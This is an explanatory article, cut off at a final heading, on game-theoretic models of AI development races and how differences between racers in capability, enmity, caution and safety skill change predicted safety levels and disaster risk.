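# How AI race models change when actors differ in values and competence separately

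## What is an AI race model, and how can the racers in it differ?

An AI race model is a mathematical description of two or more developers, usually companies or states, that compete to build a powerful AI system first and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Researchers use these models to work out how much safety the competitors give up and what might lead them to give up less. The models derive from economists' models of firms racing for a patent, but add the danger that a winner who hurried may cause a disaster that also harms everyone who lost. Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

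Research on AI races relies heavily on theory because there is little data, which is the reason Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) give for building a model in *To regulate or not*. But a model is only as good as its assumptions about the racers. Most of the well-known models let racers differ in capability but give them all the same fear of disaster and the same dislike of losing, whereas real competitors differ in all three at once.

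### A game between two developers

In game theory, a game consists of some players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. Take two equally capable developers, A and B. Each can be careful or hasty. A careful project never causes a disaster. A hasty project always beats a careful one to the finish, but then causes a disaster one time in ten. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Each developer values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by the other at 0.4, and a disaster at −1. These numbers are only an illustration and come from no published paper. They give A the following average payoffs:

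| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| **A is hasty** | 0.80 | 0.53 |

For instance, A's expected payoff is 0.26 when A stays careful and B rushes, because B wins and A then receives 0.4 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1.

A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A does better by being hasty whether B is careful (0.80 against 0.70) or hasty (0.53 against 0.26), and the same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others'. Here the only equilibrium is for both developers to be hasty and get 0.53 each, although both would get 0.70 if both were careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might drift into such a position gradually, with each repeatedly trimming its safety a little in response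 to the others doing the same.

If both developers instead rate a disaster at −3, rushing past a careful rival brings only 0.60, less than the 0.70 from staying careful, so two careful developers have no reason to change. But if B is hasty, A still does better by rushing (0.33 against 0.06). The game now has two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both are hasty, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players reach.

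In a game with private types, developers no longer know everything about each other. A racer's type is the set of facts about it that rivals may not know, such as how capable it is or how bad it considers a disaster. Suppose each developer rates a disaster at either −1 or −3, knows its own rating, and knows only the odds for its rival. A −1 developer rushes whatever its rival does. A −3 developer's best choice depends on which type it is likely to face. If it expects other −3 developers to be careful, being careful is its better choice only if the chance of facing a −1 developer is below about 27%. In an equilibrium of such a game, called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type makes the choice that is best on average against the types it may face.

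Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge about the teams' capabilities: no team knows any of them, each team knows only its own, or every team knows them all. They argue that a team might not know even its own capability because it knows what staff and money it has but not how hard the problem is, so it cannot tell how far those resources will take it.

### The skeleton that many models share

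The standard model replaces the choice between careful and hasty with a sliding scale. Each racer has a capability *x*, which is how fast it could develop the technology if it took no precautions. It picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the probability that its technology causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is

k = x − s

In the simplest version, the racer with the highest *k* always wins. A disaster then follows with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level; the losers' precautions make no difference. Suppose the leader has capability 1.5 and the follower 1.0. If the leader picks a safety level of 0.8, its performance is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.3. The leader can therefore be safer than the follower and still win, as long as the difference in their safety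 levels is smaller than its lead in capability.

There are three payoffs. A racer gets 1 for its own safe win, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and −*d* if anyone causes a disaster. The number *e* is enmity, the loss from seeing a rival win safely instead of winning safely oneself. The number *d* is caution, or how far below zero the racer puts a disaster. In the example above *e* was 0.6, and *d* was first 1 and then 3. If racer *i* wins with probability *P* and its rival *j* wins otherwise, racer *i* can expect

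P × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)d] + (1 − P) × [sⱼ(1 − e) − (1 − sⱼ)d]

The first bracket covers the races that *i* wins, safely or not, and the second covers those that *j* wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression, with different letters, for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence.

Armstrong and colleagues have no separate *d*. They set the value of a disaster at 0 and let enmity run from 0 to 1, so that at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. This simplification makes it impossible to tell whether a team with an enmity of 0.3 dreads disasters or just doesn't mind losing very much.

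Certain victory for the best performer is also a strong assumption, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a formula that economists call a contest success function. Racer *i* beats racer *j* with probability

exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ))

The parameter *m* is decisiveness, or how likely a small lead in performance is to win the race. At *m* = 0, the racers are equally likely to win whatever they do. As *m* approaches infinity, the model approaches the original one, in which the better performer always wins.

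In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can pause, with a safety level of 1, or race, with a safety level of 0.85. If only one of two equally capable states races, it leads by 0.15 in performance. This lead raises its chance of winning far more when the race is more decisive. The paper does not report the probabilities, but the formula gives the racing state a 54% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 68% at *m* = 5 and 82% at *m* = 10.

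Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology is a new version of a familiar one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort offered no clear gain. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American planners to forecast how long the work would take. Other models measure the lead differently. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies the formula to the dates on which AI labs reach a milestone, and sets the sensitivity so that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

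### Five ways in which racers can differ

The plainest difference is speed. One racer has more chips, money or talent than another, and therefore a higher *x*.

Racers can also differ in safety skill. In the equation k = x − s, every racer gives up one unit of performance for each unit of safety. Some developers may give up less, because they have better testing methods or a design that is easier to control. If *q* is the amount of safety a racer gets for each unit of performance it gives up, performance becomes k = x − s/q. To reach a safety level of 0.8, a racer with *q* = 1 gives up 0.8 units of performance and a racer with *q* = 2 gives up 0.4.

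Caution and beliefs about risk are easy to confuse, and the Manhattan Project shows the difference. In 1942 some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, retells the story from their memoirs. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, expressed an extreme value judgment when he wrote that it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending mankind. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million. Hans Bethe was convinced that the explosion could not set off such a reaction, so he could continue the work in good conscience while caring as much about the end of the world as Compton did. In the model, Compton has a very high *d*, whereas Bethe holds a different belief about the risk.

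A racer who thinks a disaster is unlikely can behave much like one who cares little whether it happens. The distinction still matters because evidence can change a belief about the danger without changing the racer's values. Racers may also be wrong about one another's capability, caution or intentions.

The racers' goals affect the model through enmity, *e*. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why *e* may be high. The competitors may already be enemies. The United States would presumably not have run the same risks if Britain, rather than Germany, had been the other country pursuing the bomb. Or the technology may shift power so much that losing the race is itself dangerous, which is hardly true of a new fighter jet. In both cases, A's enmity depends partly on B, since it measures what A loses if B wins. Rivals have little to fear from a developer that would share the benefits widely,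 so their *e* toward it is low, but its *e* toward them can still be high. The basic model doesn't require enmity to be equal in both directions, although published models nearly always make it so.

### Why "a responsible lab" is not one thing

Everyday labels don't distinguish between these differences. Suppose two labs both have capability 1.2 and work at a safety level of 0.8. An auditor would rate them the same, and the press might call them both responsible. The first lab is safe because it cares a great deal about avoiding disasters (*d* = 9). It has ordinary safety skill, so its precautions reduce its performance by 0.8, to 0.4. The second lab cares less about disasters (*d* = 1) but has twice the safety skill, so the same level of safety reduces its performance by only 0.4, to 0.8. There is no reason to expect the two labs to react alike when a rival speeds up. A new chief executive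 could quickly undo the first lab's caution, whereas the second lab's skill would survive a change of leadership, and rivals could acquire it too if the lab published its methods.

The phrase "a dangerous state" is even vaguer. It can mean a government that cares little about casualties (low *d*), one that would hate to lose (high *e*), one whose victory its rivals would dread (high *e* among those rivals), or one whose engineers are bad at safety (low *q*). Often the speaker also means that the state is close to winning, which concerns *x*.

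Emery-Xu and colleagues isolate the first meaning in an extension to their model. They suppose that democracies see a disaster as more harmful than autocracies do, and they draw each state's view of a disaster independently of its capability. This separates caution from speed, but it also assumes that the two are unrelated. They concede in a footnote that democracy and income tend to go together worldwide, though perhaps not among states already in a race. If the two do go together among racing states, the more cautious racer will also tend to be the faster one.

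### What the published models let vary

Not every model keeps to the skeleton, and some of the departures change what a difference between racers means.

Capability is a fixed trait in the skeleton, but it can grow in two other models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), it is a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and both states have the same chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can deploy a risky version of the technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Danger arises when the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Fudenberg and Koh study when firms will practise pacing, which means holding development to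 the speed at which safety work advances. In both models, the leading racer has more capability but no greater ability to advance.

Models also differ in the source of the disaster. In Polborn's model, the least restrained player sets the risk for everybody, whether or not that player wins. In Gan's, every lab adds to one shared hazard. In the main version of Han and colleagues' model, a developer that skips safety may lose its own gains while its rival is unharmed; a supplement covers shared setbacks. Their developers do not calculate best responses but follow fixed rules, either always safe, always unsafe, or safe until the other player is unsafe, and rules with higher payoffs spread by imitation. A follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), again gives both players the same safety cost, benefit and gain in speed.

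*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A catastrophe hits every firm, whoever caused it, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. The model also covers a government-sponsored project that puts safety first, a rare case of a racer with different goals.

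| Model | What differs between racers | What all racers have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability | Enmity, value of a disaster, price of safety |
| Stafford and colleagues | Current knowledge, which both states can see | Enmity, chance of learning, risk of each kind of deployment |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capability; in one extension, also the cost of a disaster | Enmity, decisiveness, price of safety |
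| Han and colleagues | Rule of behaviour: safe, unsafe or conditional | Safety cost, gain in speed, prizes, chances of detection and setback |
| Polborn | Value of winning relative to a catastrophe | Technology, effect of restraint on strength and risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Goals, if a public project that puts safety first enters | High value of being first, exposure to any firm's catastrophe |
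| Roussel and colleagues | Capability | Winner's advantage, cost of losing control, uncertainty, safety level when racing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Current capability | Top speed, safety threshold, hazard, profit function, discount rate |
| Gan | Nothing, except when one lab commits to restraint | Computing power, technology, prize, stake in survival, discount rate |

In Polborn's row, the racers differ in values but have the same capability, which reverses the usual arrangement. Only the extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues lets racers differ in both capability and values, and even there both states have the same enmity. Safety skill does not appear in the middle column. Some of these gaps are deliberate simplifications. Armstrong and colleagues list unequal enmities among the refinements they left out, and Roussel and colleagues leave for future work the case where two states disagree about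 how bad a loss of control would be.

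## What does the basic model predict when racers differ only in capability?

In a 2013 report, published as an article in *AI & Society* in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues let racers differ only in capability and work out how safe the winner will be. Each of the *n* teams has a capability *x* drawn independently at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. All teams share the same enmity *e*, and the best performer always wins. A disaster has a payoff of 0, so a team that loses to a rival with safety level *s* has an expected payoff of (1 − e)s.

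The size of μ matters because full safety lowers a team's performance by exactly one unit. If μ is 10, two teams will usually be so far apart that the weaker one could not catch up even by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being slightly more reckless than the rest. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes μ as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. μ also sets how far apart the teams are likely to be. Only differences in performance decide the race, so giving every team the same extra capability would change nothing.

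### When nobody knows any capability

Teams that know nothing about their positions all face the same problem. In equilibrium they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut changes the result only if the team was about to lose to its best rival by less than ε, and the chance of that is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. In those races the team gets *s* instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of *es*. But in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team has no reason to move when the gain equals the cost:

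(ε/μ) × es = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If the answer is above 1, every team chooses 1.

The gain from cutting shrinks as *s* falls, because a technology that will probably cause a disaster is less worth winning, so teams usually stop cutting before they reach zero. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes the same point more generally. The winner has a lot to lose if its own technology goes wrong, so precautions benefit the team that takes them. Without that benefit, no team would take any, even if it had no competitors.

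In the formula, the number of teams affects the risk a team faces from cutting corners. With ten teams instead of two, a team that cuts corners is much less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to hurt it.

### When each team knows only its own

A team that knows its own capability can choose its level of safety accordingly. More capable teams must still perform better in equilibrium, because otherwise a team could gain by giving up some of its capability. So a team with capability *x* wins whenever all the others have less.

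With two teams, the chance of that is x/μ. Suppose safety rises in proportion to capability, s = ax. Performance then rises by only 1 − a for each unit of capability, so the teams' performances lie closer together than their capabilities do. A cut of ε therefore takes a team past any rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − a) higher than its own. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

ε/((1 − a)μ) × eax = ε × x/μ, so that a = 1/(1 + e)

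With *n* teams there are n − 1 rivals to overtake, and the same steps give

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a limit of 1. At e = 1, a team with one rival and a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75. The weaker team takes more risk because it seldom wins. It pays for its recklessness only in the rare races where it comes first.

### When everyone knows every capability

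Here all that matters is the gap between the leader and the follower. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake. If the leader's safety level is *s*, a follower that accepts defeat expects (1 − e)s. To overtake, it must choose a safety level slightly below s − gap, which is then also its expected payoff. It stays behind as long as

s − gap ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ gap/e

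The leader therefore chooses gap/e, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as *e*.

If two racers have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety level is 0.6. The follower's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it loses and slightly less than 0.3 if it overtakes, so it doesn't try to overtake. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.7, the follower could expect almost 0.4 by overtaking, which is more than the 0.35 it would get by losing.

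A follower that loses still chooses a safety level, and that choice limits how safe the leader can be and still win. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the follower's level as (1 − e) times the leader's, which is 0.3 in the example. Both teams then have a performance of 0.9, and the leader wins because ties go to it. If the follower were any safer, the leader could be safer too.

The gap/e equilibrium is the safest of several. For example, if the follower chose 0.1, the leader would have to drop to 0.4 to stay ahead, and neither would then want to change. But gap/e is still the most sensible equilibrium to pick, because a follower gains nothing by choosing 0.1 and would regret it if it happened to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that when luck plays some part, there is only one equilibrium, which approaches gap/e as the role of luck shrinks.

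### Two worked examples

The overall risk of disaster is the winner's average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. With private information, this means averaging 1 − s(x) over the capability of the best team. When everyone knows everything, it means averaging 1 − gap/e over the distance between the top two. For two teams, the integrals come to:

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
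|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(2e) | 1 − μ/(2e), or 0 if μ ≥ 2e |
| Only their own | x/(1 + e) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)), or (1 + e)²/(3μ²) if μ ≥ 1 + e |
| All capabilities | gap/e | 1 − μ/(3e), or e/μ − e²/(3μ²) if μ ≥ e |

Armstrong and colleagues plot their results as curves, so the risks given from here on are new calculations from their formulas.

In a two-team race with μ = 2 and e = 1, capability matters a good deal, but losing is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both choose s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1 and the risk is zero. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level to half that capability. The better of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them is at least 1 in a quarter of races, and those races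 are safe. The risk averages 5/9 in the other three quarters, so the overall risk is 5/12.

When μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the teams mind losing less, but a small cut in safety can now make up for a large shortfall in capability. With no information, teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. With private information, even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only 1/3, and the risk is 78%. With public information, the average capability gap is 1/6, the leader's average safety level is 1/3, and the risk is 67%.

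| | No capabilities known | Only own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

### What raises and lowers the risk

Armstrong and colleagues draw conclusions about the importance of capability, enmity, the number of teams and information. The one about capability is the most secure. In all three cases, risk falls as μ rises, until it reaches zero. If μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. They see little that anyone can do to raise μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

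Lower enmity also reduces the risk in every case, and the authors see more room to act on it, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. How much it helps depends heavily on what the teams know. In the race with μ = 0.5, cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces the risk from 50% to zero when nobody knows anything and from 67% to 2% when everyone knows everything. With private information, the risk falls only from 78% to 67%.

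This last result holds even though teams with an enmity of 0.01 hardly care who wins. Each team chooses a safety level almost equal to its capability, so all their performances lie between 0 and 0.005. A team with a capability of 0.3 has a safety level of about 0.297. If it raised that level to 0.3, it would lose to practically any rival, including a much weaker one with a safety level of 0.1. Extra caution by one team would therefore mostly let a less careful team win. Full safety for every team is an equilibrium only when enmity is exactly zero.

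The result matters for schemes that work by lowering enmity. Bova and colleagues use the model to study the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI firms promise in advance to donate a large share of any enormous profits. A firm then has less to lose if a rival wins. If firms pledge a share τ of the prize, and see the donated money as *w* times as bad as a disaster, enmity shrinks from *e* to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

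With e = 0.5 and w = 0.4, pledging half the prize lowers the effective value of e to about 0.31, so a leader with a known gap of 0.2 would raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.64. Bova and colleagues focus on races where capabilities are public and find that firms often gain from pledging, because the added safety is worth more to them than the money they give up. With two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, they would gain from pledging the whole prize as long as w is no more than about 0.4. But a partial pledge would do little in a race where firms hide their progress and small cuts in safety can win. With μ = 0.5, pledging half the prize cuts the risk only from 78% to 75% if capabilities are private, compared with a drop from 67% to 49% if they are public.

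The effect of extra teams is less uniform. The following figures are for an enmity of 0.5:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **μ = 0.5** | | |
| No capabilities known | 50% | 80% |
| Only own known | 78% | 86% |
| All known | 67% | 83% |
| **μ = 5** | | |
| No capabilities known | 0% | 0% |
| Only own known | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| All known | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Extra teams raise the risk unless it is already zero, or capabilities are private and μ is large. With private information, more rivals make a team of any given capability less safe. But only teams with low capability take risks, and the best of five teams is much less likely to have low capability than the best of two. At this enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues still advise encouraging mergers in practice. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations,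 and the new teams would have to be kept from remembering one another's capabilities.

When capabilities are public, an extra team adds danger only if it ranks in the top two. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join, but a newcomer known to be in third place does not change the leader's safety. The model's general prediction that extra teams add danger therefore applies to teams of unknown strength, since any of them might be a close rival.

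Adding racers can also increase the risk in Gan's much newer model, which has a different structure. Labs in this model choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. If the total hazard at a given research share stays the same as labs are added, each lab races harder because it takes into account a smaller part of the danger that its own speed creates. If each extra lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

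### Does more information always make things worse?

The abstract of the 2013 report states that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, but the formulas support only part of this claim. A race in which teams know nothing about capabilities is always at least as safe as one in which they know something. Whether knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own depends on μ and *e*, as the body of the report acknowledges and the two examples show.

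With private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. The probability of this falls as 1/μⁿ. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever the second-best team is close, and the probability of that falls only as 1/μ. Public information is therefore more dangerous when μ is large. When μ is small, nearly all teams are weak enough to take risks, and private information is usually worse.

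For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the switch comes at μ = 1.67. More generally, public information is riskier if

μ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

provided that μ is at least 1 + e. Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube in place of the first square, which seems to be a slip. At e = 0.5 their version would put the switch at about 2.4, but at μ = 2 public information is already riskier, at 23% against 19%. At maximum enmity the two cases are equally dangerous up to μ = 1, and beyond that private information is safer.

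Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements. The ranking of public and private information can also reverse when luck helps decide the race.

### What the model holds fixed

A footnote in the report lists other possible refinements besides unequal enmities: vague information about capabilities, uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes, and a race that unfolds over time instead of jumping straight to the equilibrium.

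Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, which would mean that a team prefers a disaster to a rival's success. Allowing it would change little when capabilities are public, because at an enmity of 1 the follower has already dropped all its precautions and could not reduce them further. The leader's safety level at that point equals the gap.

In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call two other assumptions unrealistic: that the best performer is certain to win, and that only the winner's precautions count. They observe that top AI labs regularly publish capabilities results and still invest significantly in safety, contrary to what they think the model predicts. This is weak evidence against the model, because it predicts high safety when μ is large enough, and nobody has measured μ or *e* for these labs.

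The assumption that only the winner's precautions matter can make a large difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues also solve a version in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Under the original assumption, the race with μ = 2 and e = 1 was perfectly safe when nobody knew any capability. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, the equilibrium safety level in that race falls from 1 to 0.5. Each team now gets only half the benefit of its own precautions when it wins, and at maximum enmity it gets none when it loses.

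A more basic objection is that safety may not slow a team down. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in a comment included in *Superintelligence 28* that firms might invest in safety out of self-interest if customers rewarded it. Safety and capability could even support each other if AI systems had to work closely with people over long periods. Brundage thought the race model was too simple to fit reality well, and valued it mainly for testing assumptions and prompting richer models.

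## Is a close race more dangerous than one with a clear leader?

In the basic model, a close race is more dangerous. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is gap/e, so two equally capable racers take no precautions and the winner is certain to cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who let luck affect the result, also find that states compete less when they discover that they are far apart, and cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to race is also strongest when the racers are nearly equal.

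All three models treat the race as a single decision, so nobody can wait for the technology to become safer. In the basic model, the follower also poses no danger of its own, because it always loses. Stafford and colleagues change both assumptions in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and find that a race can become safer when the follower catches up.

The paper by Stafford and colleagues is a draft from November 2022, and no published version seems to have changed its results. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, lists it with the same findings and doesn't mention a journal. Fudenberg and Koh still cited the 2022 draft in September 2026.

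### A race with time to learn

Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both can see both levels. Every period has three steps:

1. Each state decides whether to deploy the technology, and in which version. A state at level 2 can wait, deploy a tamer level-1 version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state at level 1 can only wait or deploy its most powerful version.
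2. A deployment wins the race, causes a disaster or fails harmlessly. The more powerful version gets the first try, and the other state's version matters only if that try fails. If the versions are equally powerful, chance decides which goes first.
3. If the race is still on, each state has a probability α of moving up one level.

A state's most powerful version of the technology causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and its less powerful version does so with a smaller probability, δ₁. A level-1 version fails harmlessly with probability σ₁, and a level-2 version does so with a smaller probability, σ₂. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so its deployment cannot fail or cause a disaster.

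The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if either causes a disaster. As in the basic model, enmity (*e*) lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 losing would be as bad as a disaster.

A state with more knowledge can deploy the same technology more safely. A state at level 2 can deploy level-1 technology at risk δ₁, but a state at level 1 must accept the higher risk δ₀ for the same performance. A follower that catches up to level 2 can therefore deploy level-1 technology at the lower risk.

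### When catching up makes the race safer

The paper's second proposition compares a gap, with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, with a tie at level 2. The result depends on the product of enmity and what the authors call low-tech performance:

e × (1 − σ₁)

Low-tech performance, 1 − σ₁, is the chance that deploying a level-1 version settles the race, whether by a win or by a disaster. The authors hold the disaster risks fixed when they vary it, so a higher value means that the technology works better. For some threshold τ, which lies between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ + δ₁, there are three cases:

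| Product of enmity and low-tech performance | What the follower does | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| e(1 − σ₁) ≤ 2δ₁ | Waits | Gap = tie = 0 |
| 2δ₁ < e(1 − σ₁) ≤ τ | Waits | Tie > gap > 0 |
| e(1 − σ₁) > τ | Deploys its risky version | Gap > tie > 0 |

The proof requires the tamer version to have low risk, the powerful version to have intermediate risk, and learning to be either slow or fast. The paper's numerical calculations show a similar pattern over a wide range of other values. The analysis always uses the least risky equilibrium when the model has several.

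The lower boundary shows why the two quantities multiply. Suppose two tied states both wait until one of them masters the technology. Each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to lose e/2. If one of them deploys its tamer version once, it has a 1 − σ₁ chance of settling the race and escaping that expected loss, but also a δ₁ chance of a disaster. Deploying pays only if

(1 − σ₁) × e/2 > δ₁, or e(1 − σ₁) > 2δ₁

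A state has reason to deploy a risky system only if it minds losing enough and the system is likely enough to work.

A follower also weighs deploying now against waiting. It is more likely than the leader to lose if it waits, but the only version it can deploy now is the dangerous one. A follower with low enmity or weak technology waits, so catching up raises the risk by giving it a version worth deploying. A follower with high enmity and workable technology deploys at once, so catching up lowers the risk by letting it switch to a less dangerous version.

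Stafford and colleagues compare an AI race to the end of a running race. Runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up. A runner who is only somewhat behind may still win, but only by cutting corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise found that participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

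### How much difference does a gap make?

The proposition gives only the direction of the effect. The risks in the following table are new calculations from the model's payoffs, using parameter values that Stafford and colleagues chose for their charts. The slow technology has δ₀ = 11%, δ₁ = 1%, σ₂ = 75%, a 1% chance of learning in each period and a low-tech performance of 13%. The fast technology has δ₀ = 18%, δ₁ = 5%, σ₂ = 5%, a 25% chance of learning in each period and a low-tech performance of 50%.

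| Technology | Enmity | Follower in the gap | Risk with a gap | Risk in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| Slow | 0.5 | Waits | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Slow | 0.95 | Deploys | 43.7% | 7.2% |
| Fast | 0.3 | Waits | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| Fast | 0.6 | Deploys | 19.3% | 18.9% |

With the slow technology and an enmity of 0.5, the tie is riskier, as the proposition requires, but only by 0.03 percentage points. The leader already deploys its tamer version, so a second state doing the same barely raises the chance that the race ends badly. The difference is larger only when enmity is between about 0.15 and 0.18. In that range the leader also waits, and the risk is 3.6% with a gap and 7.2% in a tie.

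At an enmity of 0.95, a race with a gap is about six times as dangerous as a tied one. Each deployment by the follower has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 2% chance of winning. Over the whole race, these deployments raise the follower's chance of winning from 3% to 9% and the risk of disaster from 7% to 44%. The follower still gains slightly, with an expected payoff of −0.89 instead of −0.93, because a disaster is hardly worse for it than losing.

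That is an extreme set of values. With the slow technology, the follower gambles only if being beaten is at least 86% as bad as a disaster. Presumably few governments would consider defeat that bad if the disaster threatened human survival, though some might if it were a serious accident. With the fast technology, which works better, the follower starts to gamble at a much lower enmity of about 0.32.

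The fast technology also reverses which of the two effects is larger. At low enmity, the tie is twice as dangerous as the gap, because tied states deploy their most powerful versions while a lone leader deploys its tamer one. At high enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions whether or not they are tied, and the gap is only slightly more dangerous than the tie. The proposition does not cover these cases, because it applies only when tied states choose the tamer version.

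A capability gap therefore has no fixed effect on safety. Knowing that one developer is six months ahead of another is not enough to tell whether a narrower lead would be more dangerous. That also depends on how bad the racers think losing is compared with a disaster, and on how well the follower's current technology works. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that higher enmity never reduces the risk, whereas safer technology can increase the risk by making states more willing to deploy it.

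### Whose enmity matters?

Both states have the same enmity in the model, so the proposition cannot show whether the danger comes from a hostile follower, a hostile leader or both. Stafford and colleagues don't solve the case where enmity differs, so the answer here is an inference from their payoffs.

Suppose that learning is very slow and the leader keeps deploying its tamer version. The race goes on until some deployment settles it, and every level-1 deployment is equally likely to do so. The follower therefore only has to compare the cost of a try by the leader with the cost of a try of its own. A try by the leader costs it e(1 − σ₁ − δ₁) + δ₁ on average, since the leader may win or cause a disaster. A try of its own costs it δ₀. It prefers to deploy if

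e > (δ₀ − δ₁)/(1 − σ₁ − δ₁)

This condition includes the follower's *e* but not the leader's. For the slow technology, the threshold is 0.83, or 0.86 with the 1% chance of learning included.

The leader's enmity matters in a less direct way, because it affects whether the leader deploys at all. If the leader waits, the follower has time to catch up and less reason to gamble. Giving the two states different enmities in the slow race leads to these risks:

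| Leader's enmity | Follower's enmity | Risk with a gap | Risk in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 43.7% | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 3.6% | 7.2% |

A hostile leader adds no risk here if the follower is only moderately hostile. A hostile follower makes the gap very dangerous if the leader's enmity is 0.5, but not if it is 0.1. A leader with an enmity of 0.1 is willing to wait, and even a follower that hates losing then does better by waiting too.

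This last result is fragile, because the same pair of states has a second equilibrium in which both deploy and the risk is 43.7%. If the leader expects the follower to gamble, waiting is no longer safe, because a follower that gambled while the leader waited would bring the risk to 75%. By deploying its tamer version, the leader may win before the follower's next attempt. Even a leader that did not mind losing would therefore deploy to end the race sooner. Stafford and colleagues note the same motive for pre-emption in their model and compare it to the incentives for preventive attack in theories of deterrence.

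### More racers and other sources of danger

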